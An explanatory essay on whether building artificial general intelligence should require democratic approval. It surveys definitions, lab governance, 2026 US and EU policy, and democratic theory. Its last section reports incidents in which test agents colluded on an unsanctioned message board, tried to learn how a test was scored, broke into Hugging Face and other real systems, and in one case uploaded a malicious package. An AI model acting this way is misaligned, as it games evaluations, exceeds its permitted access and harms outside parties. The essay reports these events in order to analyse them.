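# Should building artificial general intelligence be a political decision?

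## What is being decided, and what would make the decision political?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human cognitive work at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models, and several have made AGI an explicit goal. No electorate or legislature has voted on whether they should pursue it. Some philosophers and campaigners argue that a choice this large should be made through democratic politics. Others reply that engineers and markets should decide, or that competition between companies and states has left no choice to make. People who talk about building AGI often mean different systems by "AGI" and different acts by "building", which makes the argument hard to follow.

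### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. People have since used the term to mean several different things.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines it as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), uses the higher standard of a well-educated adult and takes its tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental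 abilities. It scores a model on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. A system that did most paid work but could not retain what it learned last week would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but would fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A system with all the mental abilities of an educated adult, but without the expertise of a surgeon or a tax lawyer, might pass their test and still not meet the charter's definition.

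That is roughly what happened in public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, and no test is generally accepted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were general even though they were not very good. Earlier in the year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that claims that AGI has arrived succeed only by redefining the term. So a law that required a vote "before anyone builds AGI" might already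 be years too late, or might not apply for years, depending on which definition its drafters used. Some writers conclude that the decision should not be about AGI at all.

Superintelligence is easier to define, though its definitions also differ in how much capability they require. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines it as systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues require a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

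The AI systems of late 2026 do a great deal of skilled work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original measurements, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks in November 2026 and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Genewein and colleagues list some achievements of the strongest systems: a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly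 a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system found and provisionally patched. Results are more mixed on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that on messy real work AI manages far shorter tasks than the benchmark charts imply.

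### Four decisions

The word "building" covers four decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal distinguish two of them in *AGI and Democracy* (2023). They complain that public debate has dealt only with guardrails, meaning ways to limit the harm from systems that companies will build anyway, and has skipped what they call the greenlight, meaning whether anyone should build AGI in the first place. The other two decisions are how fast to go and whether to release the finished system to customers or the public. A person can answer each of the four differently without contradiction, for example by wanting AGI built, but slowly, with strict guardrails, and never sold.

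In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, called on all the labs to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). The dispute was about how fast to build AGI rather than whether to build it, since a lab that slows down is still building. A public that wanted AGI later could have supported the call, and so could a public that did not want it at all.

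Building a model and releasing it are separate decisions, but they are easy to confuse because most people first encounter a model when it is released. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. By October 2026, most of the acceleration was due to AI systems that Anthropic had not released, so a rule that covered only release would not have applied to them.

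The four decisions affect one another. If a law requires, as a safeguard, proof of control that no engineer can yet supply, it amounts to a decision not to build AGI for now. Speed can also determine safeguards. OpenAI's charter expresses concern that a late race to AGI could leave no time for adequate precautions. Still, agreement on one decision does not imply agreement on the others. In particular, a company's acceptance of strict safety rules does not show that anyone outside the company wanted AGI built.

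### Three senses of "political"

People who call AGI a political matter may mean that it distributes power and risk. Some people will own the systems, some will lose work to them, and some will bear the damage if they fail. Others may mean that the choice depends on values about which reasonable people disagree, and that measurement can't settle the disagreement. Or they may mean that the choice falls under public authority, so a legislature, a court or an electorate can make it and answer for it. A political decision in the full sense binds a whole community, depends partly on contested values and is answerable to public authority.

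A question can be political in the senses of power and values even when public authority plays no part in deciding it. For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract, so an agreement that came to light in December 2024 tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they announced new terms that ended the clause and made payments independent of OpenAI's technical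 progress.

The clause distributed power, since it determined who would hold rights to what might be the most valuable technology. It also depended on contested values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) observe in *Unsocial Intelligence* that defining AGI by economic value treats other kinds of work as worth less. Defining it by investors' profits devalues that work considerably more. Yet two companies wrote, rewrote and dropped the test by agreement between themselves.

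This does not mean they did anything improper. Free societies leave many consequential, value-laden choices to private parties, sometimes deliberately. A newspaper that endorses a candidate is exercising power over a contested question, but few people want a ministry to approve the endorsement. Showing that AGI distributes power and depends on value judgments is therefore not enough to show that a public body should decide about it. That claim needs its own argument, and it is the one in dispute, since hardly anyone denies that AGI would be political in the other two senses.

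### What experts can and cannot settle

Whether to build artificial general intelligence is only partly a technical question, though people often call it technical as a reason to leave it to specialists. The technical parts include what a given system can do and how likely it is to fail in a given way. Better testing cannot settle how much risk to accept, or for whose benefit, because those are not technical questions.

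A crude calculation shows how the two kinds of question fit together. Suppose that building AGI either goes well, with benefit B, or ends in catastrophe, with loss L, and that the probability of catastrophe is p. If we weigh only expected gains and losses, building is worth it when (1 − p)B > pL, that is, when p < B/(B + L). Experts can try to estimate p, but the ratio of L to B depends on how bad one thinks the catastrophe would be relative to the benefit. A voter who puts the loss at nine times the benefit will accept any risk below 10%, while one who puts it at ninety-nine times the benefit will accept only a risk below 1%.

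If some experts put the risk at 2% and others at 8%, resolving their dispute would not bring the two voters closer together, because the bold one would build at either figure and the cautious one would refuse at either. Technical findings could end the voters' disagreement only by showing that the risk is outside the range where their values lead to different choices, for instance that it is one in ten thousand or one in two.

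The formula also adds up gains and losses as if one person received them all. If the gains go mostly to shareholders and early customers while the losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk, many would reject the gamble even when the total is positive. Whether gains to some can make up for risks to others is an old question in moral philosophy, and a machine-learning researcher has no special authority to answer it.

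Experts also cannot settle what should happen while they disagree. Development could continue until someone shows that it is dangerous, or stop until someone shows that it is safe. Signatories of an October 2025 statement, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), wanted it to stop. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Scientists can say whether that consensus exists, but how safe is safe enough is not entirely for them to decide. They also cannot supply the public buy-in, which the signatories evidently thought necessary even with a scientific consensus.

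Technical and political questions are harder to separate than this suggests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who measures it has already decided which abilities matter. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with adults who have at least finished secondary school, which is a sensible baseline but still a choice. Readers therefore have good reason to ask who designed a test and why, but not every finding is political. Whether a model can find a flaw in Linux does not depend on anybody's values. Burnell and colleagues also warn that vague measurement hinders responsible governance, and a public that decided about AGI without good technical evidence would only partly understand what it was choosing.

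### Authorisation, oversight and input

The public can have a stronger or weaker say in building AGI. Democratic authorisation means prior approval through a process in which citizens or their representatives can refuse. Public oversight is weaker because a developer can begin without permission, although a public body can inspect its work and enforce rules on it. Public input is weaker still because the developer gathers people's views but sets the agenda and makes the final decision.

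Input, oversight and authorisation differ in what happens when the public objects. Suppose a lab plans to train a system it expects to be AGI. It might invite a thousand people to discuss how the system should answer questions about abortion, then publish and adopt all their recommendations. That would be input, perhaps of high quality, but the lab could still train the system even if the participants said they would rather it didn't. Under oversight, a regulator could examine the training run and punish breaches of the safety rules, but a lab that followed the rules could finish the run however unpopular it was. Under authorisation, the run could not start without approval. Lazar and Pascal have this gap in mind when they write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that accepts inputs has already decided which questions they can influence.

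Calling a process "authorisation" can overstate how much control it gives the public. A vote held after training has finished is not prior approval, and a vote that the organisers would ignore if they lost is closer to input. The October 2025 statement leaves open how much control the public would have, since "strong public buy-in" could mean a favourable poll, an act of parliament or a referendum.

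The degree of control can also differ across the four decisions. A government might require approval for every release, inspect safeguards occasionally, and have no say over whether or how fast a lab builds. Its citizens would then have a veto over the products they can buy, but a lab could still use models like the ones METR found inside Anthropic to build their successors without permission.

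## Who decides now?

An American company does not need anyone's permission to train a more capable AI model. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that as of February 2026 there were no federal rules on AI safety, although 38 states had adopted their own transparency and safety measures. So the decision falls to the people who run the company, and to anyone who can replace them or withhold funding.

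### Inside the companies

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect a board, the board hires a chief executive, and the chief executive decides what the staff will work on. Frontier labs start from the same structure and add their own checks. Anthropic has published its checks in some detail, so it is a useful example.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of the company's public models, and of any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead, and tell the board afterwards. The board has to approve a report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little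 to the danger that rivals' models already create. For the most capable models, if the public version of a report leaves out a lot, outside experts must review the full version and publish their comments. They are free to criticise it, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop after a bad review.

Anthropic also has an unusual check on its shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who select and remove some of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to select one of five directors at first and eventually three, and its members get advance notice of certain major board actions. This is a real constraint, because a trust that appoints most of the board could in principle remove a chief executive it thought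 reckless. But the public cannot choose or remove the trustees.

The company can also change its rules. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise in the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

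Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It says it will also delay if every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds, and the first promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

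Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that people had still relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later. They could both be right, but Karnofsky's defence implies that the old pledge always left the decision with the company.

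Companies sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial in an industry where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

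Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The post accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but Anthropic still controlled whether it happened and controls when it ends. Executives can also use this authority to proceed despite safety concerns. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

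Investors don't vote on training runs, but they can punish a company financially for being cautious. Before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, Amodei said that it works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", Rogelberg reports. In its prospectus, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Still, the share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the rise is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

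### What the leaders say about their own authority

On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (quoted by Rogelberg). In CBS News' article on the interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei says he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gives this as a reason for regulation.

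Altman had already raised the same problem in 2016, when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He added, in ruder terms, that if he were not involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, quoted the plan in 2024 in *Sam Altman, then and now* and asked what had become of it. *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, in the New Atlantis, sets the remark beside a later version of the idea, in which representatives of governments and international institutions would write a document on what AI systems should and should not do, and developers would follow it.

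The later proposal is narrower than the first. An elected board might have had the power to tell OpenAI to stop, depending on its terms, whereas a document about how a system should behave presupposes that somebody will build it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's position in June 2026 was that democratic governments must ultimately determine "the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms", and that no single lab should settle the pace of AI. That position covers safeguards and speed but does not mention whether to build AGI at all.

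In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a serious commitment if he means it, and he also asks for legislation that would limit what companies, including his own, may do. But "we" here means Anthropic, so someone who already believes differently can act on that belief only by persuading him, or by persuading a government to pass a law.

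### What public authority can reach

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, six in all, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord deals with advanced AI models in general, including ones that already exist. Its title is a little misleading because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and to propose a definition within 60 days.

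The signatories agreed to four layers of controls, according to Business Standard. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The government does not appoint the auditor, and there is no common method of testing.

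Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that it is not legally enforceable, though the accord's text leaves open later laws or regulations. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would work. If all six companies kept every word of the accord, they would have better controls and more people checking them, but they could still train whatever they liked. The accord governs safety but gives no public body the power to stop a system from being built or released.

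An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Sharing is voluntary, so the order cannot block a launch. Nor can it block a training run, which is normally over by the time there is a model to share. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it after pushback from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Three months after the signing, the government had still not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not tell what it was looking for. A group of advocates requested the framework in Americans for Responsible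 Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The European Union has firmer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers apply to products, so the Commission cannot forbid a company in San Francisco to train a model. The prospect of losing European customers might persuade a company that a model is not worth its cost, but that is a weaker form of control, especially if the company mainly wants the model for its own research.

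Lawyers also disagree about how early in a model's life these powers begin. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, before or apart from any sale. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, The Next Web reported in October. The Commission may soon test that argument. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. If these lawyers are right, the EU would have the least authority at the stage when a company decides to build something more dangerous.

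California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit like this comes after the harm. If the state won, the judge could make carelessness costly, and might order OpenAI to change how it tests its models or even to suspend some of the work. But the court would be considering whether OpenAI took proper care, so a company that did could build AGI without ever having to justify the project to a judge.

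### Evaluators inside the labs

Several labs have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR much the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

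Evaluators' great advantage is that they can see models well before release, whereas the June order provides for access only in the last month. METR measured the speed-up inside Anthropic after the company let it review internal data and interview staff. Without that access, the public would have had to rely almost entirely on the company's own account. Evaluators might also partly answer the Tech Trenches complaint, since someone with an employee's access could presumably see whether a training run had started.

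METR's staff are inside Anthropic at the company's invitation and cannot order anyone to stop. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators post inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public agency that can penalise the bank, and METR's staff do not. They can warn the company and, within the limits on what they may publish, tell the public what they found. Someone else would have to act on the warning, and for the decision to train a model, that is usually Anthropic itself.

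### Is this a decision by default?

Companies have gone ahead with no vote and little binding law, and Congress has largely let this happen by default. Officials elsewhere in the American government, however, have been making choices about AI all along, and most of those choices have helped the companies to build.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises a federal programme to remove regulations, adjust funding according to each state's AI climate, and advance AI infrastructure and chip manufacturing. A later White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but it had not been enacted by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Klare (2026) observes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the two directives of June 2026 were more cautious in tone, but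 that both also had the stated aim of speeding up the adoption of advanced AI. One of them, a national security memorandum, gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update how they buy AI and directed them to rapidly adopt advanced models from several vendors, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

The government is also a forceful customer. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use. Officials warned that they might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would give the military more authority to use Anthropic's products without its approval. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military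 contractors from doing business with it. Amodei called this "retaliatory and punitive" in CBS News' *Full interview*. The government had considerable leverage over the labs and used it to seek fewer limits on how the military could use AI.

Officials considered a 90-day review and settled for a voluntary 30-day one. They also encouraged the industry, bought from it and left it to regulate itself. So "by default" is wrong if it means that nobody in government chose anything. A defender of the present arrangement could reasonably call it a political decision to permit AGI development, made by an elected president who can be held accountable for it.

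But these decisions were about how to treat an industry. A government can want more data centres, or better software for its analysts, without having considered whether anyone should build AGI, and nobody put that question to a body that could have said no. The phrase is also accurate about who has to act, because a lab can start training a more capable model when its executives are ready, while anyone who wants to prevent it must first get a new law passed. Training would continue even if every official did nothing for the next year.

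## Why should the public decide?

Written out as premises, the case for a public decision about AGI looks like this:

1. Building AGI is a choice.
2. AGI would reshape nearly everyone's life, and some of the changes may be impossible to undo.
3. A decision of that kind needs the authority of the people it affects.
4. The companies building AGI do not have that authority.
5. So the public must be able to say yes or no before anyone builds it.

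Many people reject premise 1, either because they doubt that a society can refuse a useful technology or because they think rivals leave it no choice. We can assume for now that it is true. Premise 3 is the most difficult philosophically. It sounds obvious in the abstract, but it is hard to word so that it covers AGI without also covering ordinary technologies such as the bicycle.

### A democratic greenlight

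Lazar and Pascal make roughly this argument in *AGI and Democracy*. The essay dates from early 2024, despite the "March 2023" on its cover, and a slightly different version appeared in February 2024 as *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*

Lazar and Pascal start from popular sovereignty, the idea that in a democracy people govern together as equals, at least through representatives. AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, yet a few people at a few companies are deciding whether to pursue it. Lazar and Pascal call this "self-evidently undemocratic". They argue that a board of directors cannot fix this, even if it has unusual duties to the public, because it cannot represent the societies whose course AGI would change. They conclude that the public must decide whether to approve the pursuit of AGI.

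Free societies leave many consequential choices to private parties, so it is not self-evident that the public should decide whether to build AGI. Lazar and Pascal distinguish AGI from those other choices by how much it would change, but they do not say how large an effect must be before a company needs permission.

Lazar and Pascal also ask what should happen if the public says yes. Developers would still face many choices, such as which data to train a system on, and in some of these the public interest would conflict with investors' returns. Lazar and Pascal expect the investors to win once they have put in tens of billions of dollars, whatever the company's legal structure. Their example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he was back within days. Even after a yes vote, they therefore want close public oversight of the companies, as well as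 a publicly funded "public option" that would do AI research purely in the public interest.

In late November 2026, after Dario Amodei said he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, replied that any such process "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place". Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles behind its model Claude. Lovely regards such exercises as little more than market research because participants cannot reject the AI itself.

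He also points out that, by Amodei's own estimates, powerful AI could arrive before governments are ready to govern it jointly. Amodei told CBS in September that he was open to some kind of joint governance by elected governments, but that it would take years. He has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027.

Lovely also predicts that no public would vote for AGI if it had the chance. His claim about where a democratic process should begin does not depend on this prediction, because a public that would vote yes has just as much right to be asked.

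*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the same question first for a different reason. It argues that the long-term evolutionary value of general intelligence is uncertain and may be negative. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, assumes that somebody should build them. The paper concludes that AGI's builders owe a better justification than "we can", but not that governments should prohibit AGI. Even if the question comes first logically, it may be hard to answer first, because much of the evidence about whether AGI would be safe comes from building slightly weaker systems. If the public decided very early, it would know little, but if it waited for good evidence, it might no longer be able to refuse.

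### If AGI works as intended

Lazar and Pascal make a second claim, which applies even if engineers learn to make AGI safe and controllable. A system that is better than most people at cognitive tasks would very likely be better at governing, which includes designing, carrying out and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and workplaces would have good reason to give it those tasks, and so would the agencies that run transport, health care and elections. If it performed well, people would be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually to let it set their priorities. Lazar and Pascal call this gradual handover, in which nobody seizes power, "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path".

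Lazar and Pascal argue that the obvious answer, keeping people in charge of the machine, is a "doomed project", because decades of research on automation show that people who leave a task to a machine fail to step in at the critical moment. That is too sweeping, since airline pilots supervise autopilots and usually take over well enough. But pilots train constantly for a task they understand. A legislature would be in a much weaker position if it supervised a system that drafted better laws than its members could, in ways they couldn't understand.

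A people can delegate power and still govern itself. Voters let central banks set interest rates, for example, and their representatives can take that power back. Discussing states that cede powers to the European Union, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that a people still makes its own laws as long as the body it gives authority to stays responsive to its wishes. By that test, a parliament could let an AGI run the tax system only if switching the AGI off remained a realistic option.

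The same essay also challenges the conclusion that the public may say yes. Goodin argues that a sovereign people has no right to bind its successors, because each generation must be free to make its own laws. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that respect for people's choices gives no reason to respect a choice to sell oneself into slavery. If AGI would permanently end self-government, a majority that approved it would be giving away something that also belonged to later majorities. So if Lazar and Pascal's prediction is right, there may be a kind of AGI that no public has the authority to approve.

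### What touches all

Premise 3 goes back to a rule in Roman law that "what touches all should be approved by all", as translated in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015). The rule appears in the Codex of the sixth-century emperor Justinian, where it dealt with several guardians who shared responsibility for one ward. Medieval lawyers applied it much more widely.

Its modern descendant is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces the idea through a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to object. The complaint against the frontier labs is similar, but it requires applying the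 principle to companies. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose 1970 wording is the usual modern starting point, applied it only to the decisions of governments, while many of the writers Fung and Gray survey extend it to companies.

It is hard to say who counts as affected. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) shows that giving a vote to everyone whom the decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on how the vote turns out. Approving AGI may change the lives of everyone on Earth, while refusing it may change far fewer. Goodin proposes including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. He accepts that this would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible in practice, he suggests that international law might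 compensate people for the effects of decisions in which they had no vote.

Having influence over a decision is different from being able to refuse it. Fung and Gray count speaking at a public hearing as influence, and even a rule that requires decision-makers to consider the effects on outsiders. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the same democratic tradition and calls for a right to deliberate on how developers use data, what their algorithms aim at and how people can seek redress. The all-affected principle therefore supports giving the public some say over AGI, but an argument for a public veto must also appeal to how much is at stake.

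Even a vote may give people little protection. The philosopher Anna Stilz, in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority such as the Navajo can vote in American elections and still be too small to defend its interests. Someone whose livelihood AGI would destroy might reasonably prefer an enforceable right to compensation over one vote among eight billion.

### Risk without consent

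Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire and the neighbour never finds out. Smith observes in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the man seems to have violated his neighbour's rights even though he did no harm. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him afterwards. The simplest explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk. But the man also puts his neighbour at risk when he makes toast, because toasters occasionally start fires, and people could do very little if every such risk required permission.

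Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines one way out, which is to say that only risks above some threshold violate a right. Smith finds two problems with this. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk is now below the threshold, but he still shouldn't pull the trigger. Or suppose he dumps a chemical into a river, exposing each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Each person's risk is below the threshold, but if the risks are independent, the chance that he harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

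The people along the river each face a small, separate risk, whereas the AGI catastrophe that worries many AI researchers would happen to everyone at once, so each person faces its full probability. A 2% chance would be ten thousand times Smith's illustrative threshold. The campaigner Tristan Harris, quoted in the Daily Maverick, says the heads of the top labs will privately admit to a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and asks whether they consulted the other eight billion people. His figure is hearsay, but even a figure a thousand times smaller would be a hundred times the threshold.

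Smith's solution is to separate how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it needs a special explanation. A toaster fire needs one, such as a fault in the wiring, but a bullet coming up when someone spins a revolver's cylinder does not. For AGI, that means asking whether a disaster would be a freak event or something one should expect this kind of work to produce now and then.

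In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during testing.

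Anthropic's cases partly resemble the toaster. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company also faulted the models' behavior. It judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Four companies have reported break-ins within a few months, which makes it hard to dismiss each one as a freak accident.

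The incidents also show that AI can harm outsiders while a company is still developing it. Hugging Face did not have to buy or use the agents to become their target. This suggests that the public's interest begins before a model goes on sale. But it does not show that the public should decide whether to build AGI. The obvious remedy for a badly contained test is better containment, which a regulator could require without a public decision on AGI.

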